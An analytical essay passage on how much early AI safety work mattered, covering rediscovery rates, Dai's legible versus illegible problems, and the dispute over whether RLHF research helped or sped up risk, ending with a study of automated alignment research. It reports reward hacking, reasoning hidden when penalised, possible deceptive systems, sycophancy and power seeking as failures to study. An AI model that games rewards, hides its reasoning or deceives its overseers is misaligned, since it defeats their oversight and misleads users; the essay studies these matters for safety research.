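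The OpenAI study found that reading an agent's reasoning helps to catch reward hacking, and that penalising the reasoning hides the evidence. Nobody could have known this in 2016, because the agents of the time didn't write out their reasoning in words. Researchers needed later systems to learn it, as Hanson would have expected. Early work described the problem and gave reasons to look for it.

It is harder to judge how useful the description was. An engineer who watches a model cheat on its tests can see that something is wrong without reading a 2016 paper. The concept may have helped people recognise a pattern instead of fixing each case separately, as Amodei and colleagues hoped, but no one has measured how much time this saved.

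### What defenders of the theory answer

Defenders of agent foundations can reply that the test is premature, because the agenda concerns systems smarter than people and its failure to help with weaker ones doesn't show that it will fail later. This reply is consistent with the original aims, but it means that nothing observed so far could count against the work, which leaves a funder little evidence for judging it.

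MIRI's withdrawal is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks, because it was due as much to lack of time as to lack of relevance. MIRI's chief executive wrote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that the whole alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and MIRI turned mainly to policy and communications. In the discussion of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), a commenter speaking for MIRI said that its leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, but considered the work's existence a net benefit.

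Another commenter there argued that the research should be ready for when AI systems can help carry it out. On this view, ten years of neglect matter little if the theory exists by the time capable assistants arrive. But Soares and Fallenstein had picked their problems partly because they thought people could not safely delegate them to AI. An AI with an incentive to deceive its designers is a poor choice for working out how to remove that incentive. This defence therefore works only if people can trust AI systems with this task or can check the results.

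## Lead time: what would have happened without the early work

The multiplier also depends on lead time, which is how much sooner something happened than it would have without the early work. In the steering example, a problem list written by five people has a multiplier of 19 if no other group would have published the same list before the ten-year deadline. If another group would have published it two years later, the multiplier is only 1.3. It is 4.6 for a five-year lead and 11 for an eight-year lead.

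### Bringing a result forward and changing the course

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots the value of humanity's future over time and measures the value of any change by the area between the old and new curves. Some actions bring forward progress that would have come anyway, while others change which long-run equilibrium a society ends up in, and the gap between the curves can then last as long as the equilibrium does.

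Charles Darwin gave biologists the theory of natural selection earlier than they would otherwise have had it, but probably not by much, because Alfred Wallace also devised it. In the theory of computation, Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 reached much the same result about the limits of what rules can decide, Church with a notation called the lambda calculus and Turing with an imaginary machine. Turing's paper did little to speed up the result, but it gave the field a different framework to build on. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) suggest in *Is Science Inevitable?* that Church's framework could have dominated instead, and that science would still have advanced.

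In the steering example, suppose the rival group would have published a list that directed people toward work of only average value, and that newcomers would have stayed with whichever list came first. The early list then keeps its multiplier of 19 even if the rivals were only a month behind. But if the rival list was just as good, as Church's framework may have been, being first changes the field's direction without adding value.

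*The significance, persistence, contingency framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) breaks the value of an event into the value it adds per unit of time, how long the effect lasts, and its contingency, the share of that time that is due to the event. A concept that stays in use for ten years, and that someone else would have introduced after two, has a contingency of 20%. That figure overstates the contribution of early work in a growing field, because little of the field's work happens in the first two years.

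### How often scientists make the same discovery

The sociologist Robert Merton argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the problem. In an earlier paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he held that all discoveries are in principle multiples, made independently by several people, and that those made by only one person need explaining. For example, Henry Cavendish left many findings unknown to other scientists, who later made the same discoveries themselves.

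Merton qualified this claim in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He pointed out that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the problem without solving it. If few people work on a problem, he wrote, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. The early AI safety field was so small that the claim of inevitability fits it poorly.

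Lists of famous independent discoveries show that they happen, but not how often. The economist Matt Clancy's article *How common is independent discovery?*, in New Things Under the Sun, collects attempts to measure the rate.

| What researchers examined | Share with an independent duplicate |
|---|---|
| Survey of 1,947 academics, 1966 | About 2.5% of projects |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
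| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6%, probably too high |
| US patent applications, 1996–2012 | 0.02% |

The study of technical terms is the closest comparison to naming a concept. It counted terms that more than one paper introduced in the same year, and its figure is probably too high because the same author may have written more than one of those papers.

Clancy then asked how long an idea would take to appear if its discoverer gave up. If the chance that someone else publishes it stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have done so after 20 years. Important ideas are less likely to go undiscovered because they attract more researchers. Protein structures that several teams were working on received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest, and the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions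 as the median group. If the chance that someone else publishes the idea is 10% a year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the ideas most at risk are those that look important only in retrospect, because few people are trying to find them.

The usual statistics may miss some duplicates. A common citation measure scores a paper by how far it displaces the work it built on. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) showed that a paper's score can drop from the top of the scale to the bottom if it cites another paper reporting the same breakthrough. The ten landmark papers on which this measure and the study's own measure disagreed most all belonged to breakthroughs spread over several papers. But the study also counted breakthroughs that the same authors had published in two parts,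 which are not independent discoveries.

Li and colleagues grouped 12,564 highly cited papers by the earlier work each had displaced. Most groups were small and a few were very large, and Merton's 264 cases showed the same pattern. They take this as support for Merton's view that discoveries are inevitable. But papers that displace the same earlier work are weaker evidence of this than papers that make the same discovery. And if the number of rivals varies this much, we can't infer much about any one idea from an average rate.

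Isolated communities also drift apart. During the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to papers from the other side fell by 85%, and the topics on the two sides diverged further each year. The mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years stuck on a problem, asking everyone in America who might know the answer, before learning around 1990 that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Academics mostly ignored alignment until recently, so a concept that the small alignment community missed could have stayed undiscovered for a long time.

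### What this implies for an idea that a small group names first

Suppose each researcher-year has the same chance of producing the idea from scratch, and that a field of 100 people has a 2.5% chance of doing so in a year. That is one rediscovery for every 4,000 researcher-years on average. The chance of rediscovery reaches 50% after about 27 years if the field stays at 100 people, or after about nine years if it grows by 25% a year.

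A much larger later effort therefore shortens the lead, because more people might have had the idea. However big the field becomes, early work can on average be credited with no more than about 4,000 researcher-years before somebody else would have had the idea. In the steering example, the average multiplier falls from 19 to about 12 over the ten years, and it cannot rise above 20 even if the field keeps growing for a century. With a 10% chance of rediscovery in the first year, the limit is 1,000 researcher-years and the multiplier is about 5. The rediscovery rates are borrowed from other sciences and could easily be wrong by a factor of several in either direction.

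The chance that others would have done the work anyway also depends on whether people can see the problem for themselves. Engineers could notice reward hacking once models began to cheat, but the problem of corrigibility is harder to notice while AI systems are too weak to resist correction.

A duplicate discovery can still be useful. Merton observed that scientists often overlook a new idea until somebody discovers it again, so two independent versions are more likely to be noticed than one.

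### Work outside the safety community

Estimates of lead time usually count the people in the safety community and ignore everyone else who might have done the work. Gavin Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, tried to include them. Leech, then a PhD student, started from an estimated 84,000 to 103,000 academics working on AI, and calculated the share of their work that is relevant to controlling very advanced AI:

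relevant share = (capabilities work × its overlap with short-term safety × the overlap of short-term with long-term safety) + (short-term safety work × the overlap of short-term with long-term safety)

Leech then assumed that this work was 80% less effective per unit than work aimed directly at the problem. For example, if 1% of the work of 90,000 academics were relevant, it would equal the work of 900 people, or 180 after the discount. That is several times the few dozen people who worked full-time on AI safety in 2017. The model left out industry, non-technical research and the universities' dedicated safety centres, so Leech considered the result conservative. Leech concluded that academics outside the community contributed at least as much as those inside it, to within an order of magnitude. Leech was confident that the contribution was notable, but not in the particular numbers.

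Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people with other aims will not help much with the core problems. He put the safety community's share at about 70% of all the work, weighted by value, which implies a discount well above 80%. He also noted that Leech's list of academic contributions had nine entries from about two decades, while Leech rated two results from the safety community in 2019 alone as more significant. Another commenter could not say whether ignorance of the larger risk makes a researcher's work 10% or 98% less useful. Others pointed out that a growing field branches out, so its general progress helps less and less with problems outside its main concerns. They also argued that plenty of work on one necessary part of AI safety cannot make up for neglect of another.

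The discount varies by topic. Companies that deploy AI in hospitals have to deal with unfamiliar images, so an early safety researcher working on robustness had many potential replacements. But few people outside the safety community had a reason to ask how an AI might respond to an attempt to switch it off.

Leech also expected academia eventually to do far more safety work than the safety community. By number of papers, this has happened at the leading machine-learning conferences, but the total doesn't show what would have happened without the early work. A paper is evidence that the early work steered the field if that work inspired it, but evidence that the early work was replaceable if outsiders would have written it anyway, so it can't count fully as both.

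### Problems that leaders can see and problems they cannot

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, proposed a way to tell in advance which work others will do. Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, calls a problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers can understand it and are therefore unlikely to allow deployment until it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well deploy an AI without solving it. Dai's examples of problems legible to most AI companies include a model that helps terrorists build bioweapons or says it wants to cause human extinction. Dai at first gave no examples of illegible problems, because most readers would not see them as problems, but later published a list.

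According to Dai, early work on legible problems adds little and may do harm. If leaders are waiting for a solution before they deploy, solving the problem sooner brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the problems they cannot see. In the steering example, the field does about 930 researcher-years of work a year by the deadline, so the list's entire gain of 93 equals about five weeks of work, and bringing deployment forward by five weeks would cancel it. Ord raises a similar worry about progress in general in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*. Whether speeding it up is good depends on whether it also brings forward humanity's end, and one alternative is to favour some kinds of progress over others, "changing where we are going, rather than just how soon we get there".

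Dai therefore thinks that making illegible problems legible is more important than solving either legible or illegible problems directly. Solving an illegible problem may achieve little if nobody with power sees a reason to use the solution, but leaders who can see the problem will want somebody to solve it. This supports field-defining work, because describing a hidden problem clearly can lead many other people to work on it.

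The most common objection is that leaders may deploy with known problems unsolved. One commenter noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competitive pressure to push companies into deploying a system even if they were shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. Dai replied that the argument still holds for problems that are likely to delay deployment. This answers the objection, but the argument then covers fewer problems. If few safety problems delay a release, solving most of them won't speed one up, and companies can't be relied on to solve them in time. In that case, early work on even a well-known problem could be quite hard to replace.

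Legibility is also a matter of degree and depends on the audience. A problem can be obvious to safety researchers, half-understood by a company's leaders and invisible to voters. Several commenters thought that working on a half-understood problem, for example by building a demonstration, is often a good way to make it clearer. Dai's footnote cites Paul Christiano's argument that work on a visible problem, such as aligning current models, may be a prerequisite for solving a less visible one. That argument is part of the dispute over RLHF.

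Legible problems may also be easier to solve. One commenter argued that the best time for safety work is probably just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can demonstrate the problems in experiments. The same commenter defended the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose move to Anthropic had prompted Dai's post. The commenter argued that without Carlsmith, the document describing how Anthropic's models should behave would be worse, and dangerous AI would arrive just as fast. This seems right for work that improves a product without determining its release date, which probably includes much safety work.

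Some problems may be obscure because they don't matter much, in which case Dai's advice would move scarce researchers from urgent problems to fruitless ones. Dai's distinction helps estimate who else will do the work, but not whether it is worth doing.

### Signs that work is hard to replace

It helps to ask why nobody has done the work already. *Novelty Requires Explanation* (2018), a blog post by a software researcher, gives two common answers. One is that very few people work on the topic. The blogger guesses that he has done 1–5% of all the work ever spent on shrinking the test cases that expose software bugs, so he unsurprisingly finds new things there. The other is that a recent discovery has only just made the idea possible, in which case other people who read about the discovery are probably close behind.

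The number of people likely to do the same work matters more than the size of the field. A researcher can count those who have the necessary skills, know about the question and have a reason to spend a year on it. If funders already rank the question near the top of their lists, the true number is probably higher, because visibly promising topics attract far more teams. A fault that annoys customers or embarrasses a company will also get attention without any early work, unlike one that appears only in systems nobody has built yet.

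For a benchmark, a vocabulary or a shared tool, the quality of what would have been made instead matters as much as when it would have appeared. If the next group would have produced something worse, and the field would have found it hard to switch later, the early version makes a lasting difference even if several competitors were close behind. If the alternatives would have been equally good, or users could have switched easily, the early version's only advantage is that it came sooner.

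These signs can also point to work that nobody else would do because nobody wants it. The blogger warns that a person whose interests few others share may find it harder to persuade people of an idea than to discover it, and a list has no influence if nobody reads it. The most promising candidates are ideas that few people would have had but many can recognise once somebody explains them. Even then, people may disagree about whether an idea is new. Dai was amazed that nobody could point to an earlier statement of the argument about legible problems, after two or three decades of serious discussion of AI risk. One reader replied that it was the familiar question of what others would do anyway, and that Shlegeris had covered its core in a 2023 talk.

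## Direction: the case of learning from human feedback

The gain per redirected researcher-year determines whether steering helps or harms, because it is the only term in the steering formula that can be negative. RLHF is a good case to examine because a small group of people worried about advanced AI developed it, nearly every company that builds language models adopted it, and several people who were close to the work now disagree about whether it made AI safer.

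### How the method works

Some goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down. Few people could write a formula for a good backflip by a simulated robot, but most could watch two attempts and pick the better one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained AI agents on such choices. The training repeats three steps.

1. The agent acts in a game or simulation. A person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one.
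2. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict these choices. It scores the agent's behaviour at each moment and adds up the scores over a clip.
3. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly. The new behaviour supplies new clips to compare.

The reward model turns scores into predictions with this formula:

chance of preferring clip 1 = e^(score of clip 1) / (e^(score of clip 1) + e^(score of clip 2))

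If two clips have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first. If the scores are 2 and 1, it predicts 73%. If people actually choose the first clip 90% of the time, training pushes the scores apart until the gap is about 2.2. Each comparison records only which clip a person preferred, so *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tried letting people also indicate how strongly they preferred it.

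The agents learned Atari games and simulated movement without access to the real score, from human feedback on less than 1% of what they did. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a complex new behaviour. This mattered because most machine-learning researchers Christiano had talked to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical.

The agent learns to satisfy the reward model, which is only an estimate of what people want. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added demonstrations by expert players and tested the method on nine games. In seven games the agent beat one that only imitated the experts, and in two it reached superhuman scores, but it sometimes exploited errors in the reward model, a problem known as reward hacking. The method's best-known weakness was thus documented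 four years before ChatGPT was released.

### From six authors to a standard method

The 2017 paper had six authors, most of them at OpenAI or DeepMind. One was Dario Amodei, who had led the work on the *Concrete Problems* list the year before and later co-founded Anthropic.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) writes that he tried RLHF on language models in mid-2017, but the results did not look promising enough to expand the work. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team, which completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano says he later took over the team and improved the method until it seemed ready for products.

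In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) applied learning from human feedback to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, and called the result InstructGPT. They first trained the model to imitate example answers that people had written. They then trained a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, and used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. Human evaluators preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, evaluators preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

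ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Richard Ngo (2026) recounts in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* that it grew out of WebGPT, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback to browse the internet. A member of the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". By then Irving had moved to DeepMind, where he led work on Sparrow, a chatbot also trained with RLHF. Amodei and others had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which published a similar assistant. Much of the method's early spread to the three companies thus came through a few people changing jobs.

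The recipe has changed since, and *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several variants. Direct preference optimisation drops the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, using the same formula for predicting choices. Another variant needs only a rating of good or bad for each answer. Anthropic replaced many of the human judgements with judgements by an AI system that follows written principles. In 2026, the leading companies use a mixture of human preferences, AI judgements and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. They still train language models towards outputs that a judge scores highly.

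### Ngo's critique

Ngo worked at DeepMind from 2018 and at OpenAI from 2021. According to him, the early alignment community planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities (the general power of AI systems). From about the time OpenAI was founded, a few researchers moved the field towards what he calls "pragmatic alignment". They worked inside AI companies on the strongest models available and justified their projects by the good consequences they expected. Ngo blames the wider community for accepting such arguments too readily and for almost never publicly objecting when someone misused them.

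Ngo traces the intellectual side of the change mainly to Christiano, who argued that advanced AI could come from methods much like existing ones and that researchers should learn to align such systems. Ngo thinks events have proved the prediction right, but he complains that it lent credibility to projects whose leaders had other reasons for pursuing them.

At OpenAI, Amodei pushed for larger language models partly on the grounds that safety research needed them. Irving later recalled that the team had struggled to make models follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Researchers who cared about alignment joined WebGPT because a model that could look things up might be more honest. Irving's arrival at DeepMind persuaded a sceptical company to take large language models seriously. Anthropic's first paper presented building a general language assistant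 as a way to study alignment. Ngo says that a far-sighted researcher who wanted only to make AI more capable would have done much the same work as OpenAI's RLHF papers up to InstructGPT.

Christiano, Irving and Leike regarded RLHF as a first step towards scalable oversight, which would let people check work too difficult for them to judge unaided. Ngo also argues that, to a first approximation, the next step never came. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and neither got far.

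Ngo calls this pattern "pessimization", the tendency of people to produce the opposite of their stated goals. He does not claim to know that faster AI progress has been bad for the world, because he doesn't trust himself to do the large-scale reasoning about consequences which that claim would require. But he is confident that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intended should not have great power. Much of his critique would therefore stand even if RLHF had done more good than harm.

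Some readers thought he had not ruled out a simpler explanation. One commenter on his previous post, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, suggested that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while models were weak, and that drawing attention to advanced AI was always going to tempt some people to race towards it. If so, the field may have had no feasible way to do much better, and a poor result doesn't show poor judgement.

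### Christiano's defence

Christiano published his defence in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people to evaluate what a model does and train it to do what they rate highly. He had long expected this approach to have problems, because some consequences are hard to evaluate and a deceptive system might do serious harm before anyone noticed. He worked on RLHF so that researchers could study those problems.

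In his view, the early work had several benefits:

- It let researchers observe how the basic method fails. People who are asked to fix a speculative flaw in RLHF are hard to persuade if nobody has built RLHF or seen the flaw.
- It helped set priorities. A good deal of older alignment research was necessary only if learning from people turned out to need far too much of their time.
- It gave alignment researchers engineering experience. Christiano thinks that a community which avoided every problem of commercial interest would later struggle to put its own ideas into practice.
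- More ambitious proposals use the same parts. In one of them, debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and training still depends on learning from an expensive evaluator.

Christiano also argues that the work did little harm. He says that RLHF was not that important commercially at the time, since imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that somebody else would have developed it as it became more important. He also says that safety researchers were a small fraction of the people working on AI and were not trying to speed it up. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not the top ten, and might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

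Christiano's other argument concerns overhang, the field's term for unused potential. If researchers hold back a useful technique, the public underestimates AI for longer, and progress is faster and more abrupt when people catch up. He thought most of the effective safety work would happen when researchers had systems close to being dangerous, so it was better for that period to be slow.

Ngo replies that people have made this argument for speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else, mainly the supply of chips, would hold progress back later. But Christiano and other safety researchers now take seriously the possibility that AI could improve itself rapidly through better software alone. One commenter answered that such a takeoff would still be slower if it began with fewer chips. Another noted that the steepest growth in chip spending now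 looks likely to coincide with the period of self-improvement, which would make trying to use up the overhang early very badly timed.

### How much RLHF sped things up

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed Christiano's estimate in the comments on the post. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Their estimates moved closer during the exchange but remained far apart.

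| Question | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much did ChatGPT raise investment in AI? | Would probably accept $10 billion, or 2–5% of a broadly defined total | About $10 billion, later raised by half |
| How much sooner will advanced AI arrive because of ChatGPT? | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| How much of ChatGPT's effect was due to RLHF? | Little, since training on good example dialogues would have done nearly as well | At least half |

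Part of the gap in the second row comes from Habryka's guess that money attracted by ChatGPT speeds up advanced AI three to five times as much as other AI investment. Both men said they were guessing.

The evidence on the last row is mixed. OpenAI trained one version of GPT-3.5 to imitate highly rated answers and the next with reinforcement learning on a reward model. Christiano saw only a modest improvement between them, although OpenAI may have changed other things too. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which gave erratic and hostile answers in early 2023 and apparently had not been trained with RLHF. One commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not. Another suggested that RLHF helps modestly with producing good answers and much more with avoiding bad ones, which would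 matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a product.

Ngo cites the InstructGPT result against Christiano, believing that the larger model had already been trained on example answers. But Ouyang and colleagues compared their smaller model with plain GPT-3. The smaller model had been trained on example answers as well as human feedback, so its better result reflects both kinds of training and is weak evidence of what RLHF added. Ngo also mentions Beth Barnes's warning that the model may have learned the tastes of the particular people who judged it. His complaint that Christiano's post did not discuss ChatGPT, the most obvious evidence on the question, is still fair.

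The disagreement looks large in researcher-years. By its deadline, the example field in the section on steering does about 930 researcher-years of work a year, or 18 a week. If advanced AI arrives three days sooner, the field loses about 8 researcher-years. If it arrives sooner by half of Habryka's 8–16 weeks, the field loses about 70 to 140. The problem list in that example added 93. If early RLHF work was as useful to safety as that list, its net effect was clearly positive on Christiano's figure and around zero on Habryka's.

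### What would have happened anyway

Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about lead time. Christiano expected that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have built ChatGPT with RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka answered that Schulman, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, was motivated by safety and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that the work removed an obstacle to commercial products. He added that no lab outside this circle had set up its own RLHF training before ChatGPT.

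If RLHF was about to appear anyway, the early work did little harm, but it also taught researchers little that they would not soon have learned. Habryka noticed this tension, recalling that people argued both that their work on RLHF made a real difference and that it would have little effect on AI companies. Both claims can be true if, as Christiano's position requires, an extra two years of experience helped the safety field much more than an earlier product helped the industry.

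Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small language models, but he underestimated the size needed by about two orders of magnitude. Most follow-up work on RLHF did poorly with GPT-3 and seems to have succeeded only with larger models. He called this the most compelling argument against the impact of the RLHF work, because researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and meanwhile studied methods suited to small models. Hanson's worry about acting too early applies quite well here.

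*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that even if RLHF would have come eventually, a small step forward early in a period of exponential growth can make dangerous AI arrive significantly sooner. This assumes that the growth feeds on itself, as does the claim that early safety work has a large growth effect. Someone who believes that one early researcher-year in safety leads to dozens of later ones should be willing to believe something similar about an early researcher-year in capabilities.

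### Replies from working safety researchers

Sam Marks, who leads the scalable oversight team at Anthropic, gave the most detailed reply to Ngo. He said he would have made most of the choices Christiano made, so he would have to change course if those choices had made things worse, but he wasn't convinced that they had.

Marks thought Ngo had counted the downsides and assumed the benefits were close to zero. Progress on alignment almost inevitably helps companies sell AI, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. A commercial benefit is therefore weak evidence that the work was a mistake. Marks also thought the situation in 2026 could easily have been worse. Capable models mostly refrain from the serious damage they could do, and they reason in words that people can read. He credited much of this to developers having built advanced AI out of language models.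 He agreed with Ngo that the overhang arguments looked bad or half-baked in retrospect.

Marks also defended starting with RLHF on scientific grounds, arguing that if researchers had begun with debate and it had worked, they could not have told whether the improvement came from the debating or simply from training on human judgements. Ngo answered that asking only whether a method works yields very little information, and that researchers should spend more time trying to understand surprising behaviour. He accepted that many things had gone better than expected but thought most of them were luck.

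The line between safety and capabilities research had blurred. A co-author of the study *Safetywashing* reported that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks the team tested rose closely with models' general ability, including scores on benchmarks for alignment with human preferences. A model can therefore score better on such a test by being more capable. The team recommended that researchers publish this correlation for any new safety benchmark. This is some of the firmest evidence in the dispute, but it concerns what the tests measure. A method that makes models both safer and more useful would produce the same pattern.

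Others objected to the word "pessimized". One commenter wrote that it ordinarily means people made things worse than if they had done nothing. Ngo's supporters were often using a more demanding comparison, with what the same researchers could have achieved by refusing to work on capabilities. One supporter agreed that, at any given level of AI capability, the safety community had probably not made alignment worse than it would have been without the community, but thought it might well be worse than under nearby alternatives.

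A commenter recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a severe critic of most alignment work, had approved of the RLHF research. Another clarified that he had praised a follow-up paper on summarising text, in which the researchers measured how the method breaks down when training pushes too hard on the reward model. Ngo said this should move him a bit towards the view that RLHF "was a reasonable bet at the time, and just looks bad in hindsight".

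### Size and sign

The early RLHF researchers had a large influence. Six people published a method for training game-playing agents, and within six years the three leading AI companies had each used a version of it to build a chatbot. Their effect was smaller than this suggests if others would soon have developed the method. But even the few days by which Christiano guesses he sped up the industry would be a large effect for one person to have on a worldwide industry.

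It is uncertain whether the work's net effect was good or bad, because it had several effects. It probably improved how models of a given ability behave. It also shortened the time left to prepare by between a few days and a few months, and it drew safety researchers towards commercial models and away from other work. The premise about direction depends mainly on this last effect, which is the hardest to estimate because nobody can observe the research those people would otherwise have done.

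The spread of learning from human feedback doesn't show whether it helped or harmed safety, because companies had a commercial reason to adopt it either way. Early researchers who choose work that companies will want can expect a large multiplier, so they should be correspondingly careful about whether its effect is good or bad.

### Settling on the worse option too early

A field can converge on a worse direction even if every researcher is honest and responds sensibly to evidence. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this with a model adapted from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Each scientist chooses between an old method with a known success rate and a new one whose rate is uncertain. They use whichever looks better, observe their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with, and revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. Using the old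 method produces no evidence about the new one, so once everyone has given up on the new method, the field stays with the old one even if the new one is better.

Suppose the old method works 50% of the time and the new one 60%. Five researchers each start out 70% confident that the new method's rate is 60%, and otherwise think it is 40%. Seeing three more failures than successes would lower any researcher's confidence to 41%, and the old method would then look better. The chance that failures ever outnumber successes by three in a run of results is (0.4/0.6)³, or about 30%.

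If the five work alone, each has a 30% chance of abandoning the better method, and the chance that all five do so is about 0.2%. If they instead read every result before running the next trial, they all see the same run of bad luck and behave like a single researcher, so there is a 30% chance that the whole field drops the better method for good. On average, the same number of people give up in both cases. But when they work separately, at least one is almost certain to continue, and those results can persuade the others to return to the better method once they share their findings.

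In Zollman's simulations, groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results agreed soonest but settled on the worse method more often than groups in which each scientist saw only a few colleagues' work. His example was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize. Zollman later found that stubbornness can protect a field as limited communication does, but that stubborn scientists who also communicate little may take far too long to agree.

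In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that the effect appears mainly when learning is hard, because there are few scientists, few trials or only a small difference between the methods. With plenty of good data, more communication helps. Early AI safety looks like the hard case. The field was small, its members read the same forums and often worked at the same few companies, and they had almost no way to test methods on the systems that worried them most.

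The field was in one respect worse off than in the model, where every trial gives noisy but unbiased evidence about which method is better. Work on RLHF quickly showed whether a model was more helpful, but gave little evidence about whether the method would control a system more capable than its overseers. More trials measuring helpfulness would not correct a mistake about control. Ngo might say that this is how the field went wrong, while Marks might say that the abandoned directions offered no reliable signal at all. Marks suspects that people who judge research by argument, without practical applications to test it against, tend to follow intellectual fads.

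The model gives a reason to keep some directions going without first settling who is right. In the numerical example, suppose one researcher in a hundred stays on the new method after everyone else has left. If the method is worse, this lowers the field's average success rate by a tenth of a percentage point. If it is better, and that researcher's results eventually persuade the rest, the rate rises by ten points. Keeping the researcher on the method is therefore worthwhile if there is more than about a 1% chance that it is better. In practice the chance would have to be higher, since a direction usually needs several people to make progress and its results may persuade nobody.

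A problem list that moves people into a neglected direction is worth more than one that adds the same number to a popular direction, because it produces evidence nobody else is collecting. A list that draws everyone to a single approach may be harmful even if that approach is the most promising, because it ends the tests that could show another approach is better.

However, small separate groups are hard to sustain. In the discussion of Ngo's post, Jan Kulveit described a retreat in early 2023 at which his Prague research group, Alignment of Complex Systems, noticed several simple ways to make language models more capable. The group wrote nothing about these and kept working on theory. He said that researchers get almost no credit for steps they did not take, and that the group had trouble keeping people and raising money until 2026. He thought publishing the ideas would probably have made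 the group larger and its members better known.

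## When AI systems do most of the later work

Researchers leave neglected directions partly because they need colleagues, credit and a salary. AI agents need none of these, and they have begun to do alignment research. If this automated alignment research makes up most of the later effort, that effort could be very large but short, and a few people could direct all of it.

The cost of AI labour gives an idea of how much later work AI systems could do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) estimate that running one AI researcher costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. At 2,000 hours a year, an agent-year costs $8,000, so $100 million would buy 12,500 agent-years. People had probably done only a little over 3,000 researcher-years of AI safety work by 2025. This comparison is biased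 towards the agents, because the $4 doesn't cover the computers that run their experiments, and an agent's hour may be worth much less than an expert's.

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives a reason to expect the later safety work to be brief. AI labour may speed up AI development so much that people working without AI would not have time to make the new systems safe. Safety work would then need AI labour too, and would have to fit into the same short period.

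Agents work on whatever they are instructed to. The copying share, which describes how human newcomers choose a direction, matters less when one manager can give the same task to a thousand agents. The number of agents depends mostly on money, chips and model quality, and hardly at all on how many people the early field recruited, so early work has a smaller growth effect on the labour agents supply. Its steering effect could be larger but also riskier. If ten teams each control 1,250 agent-years, a problem list that persuades one team redirects a tenth of the labour, but the list may persuade none.

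### Ten failures that researchers could already measure

Chen and colleagues asked AI agents to fix ten alignment failures, one at a time. The failures included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, reward hacking, power seeking, social bias and jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's safeguards). The agents used three to five benchmarks for each failure.

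Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round an agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the trained model. The agents posted their results on a shared leaderboard and built on each other's code.

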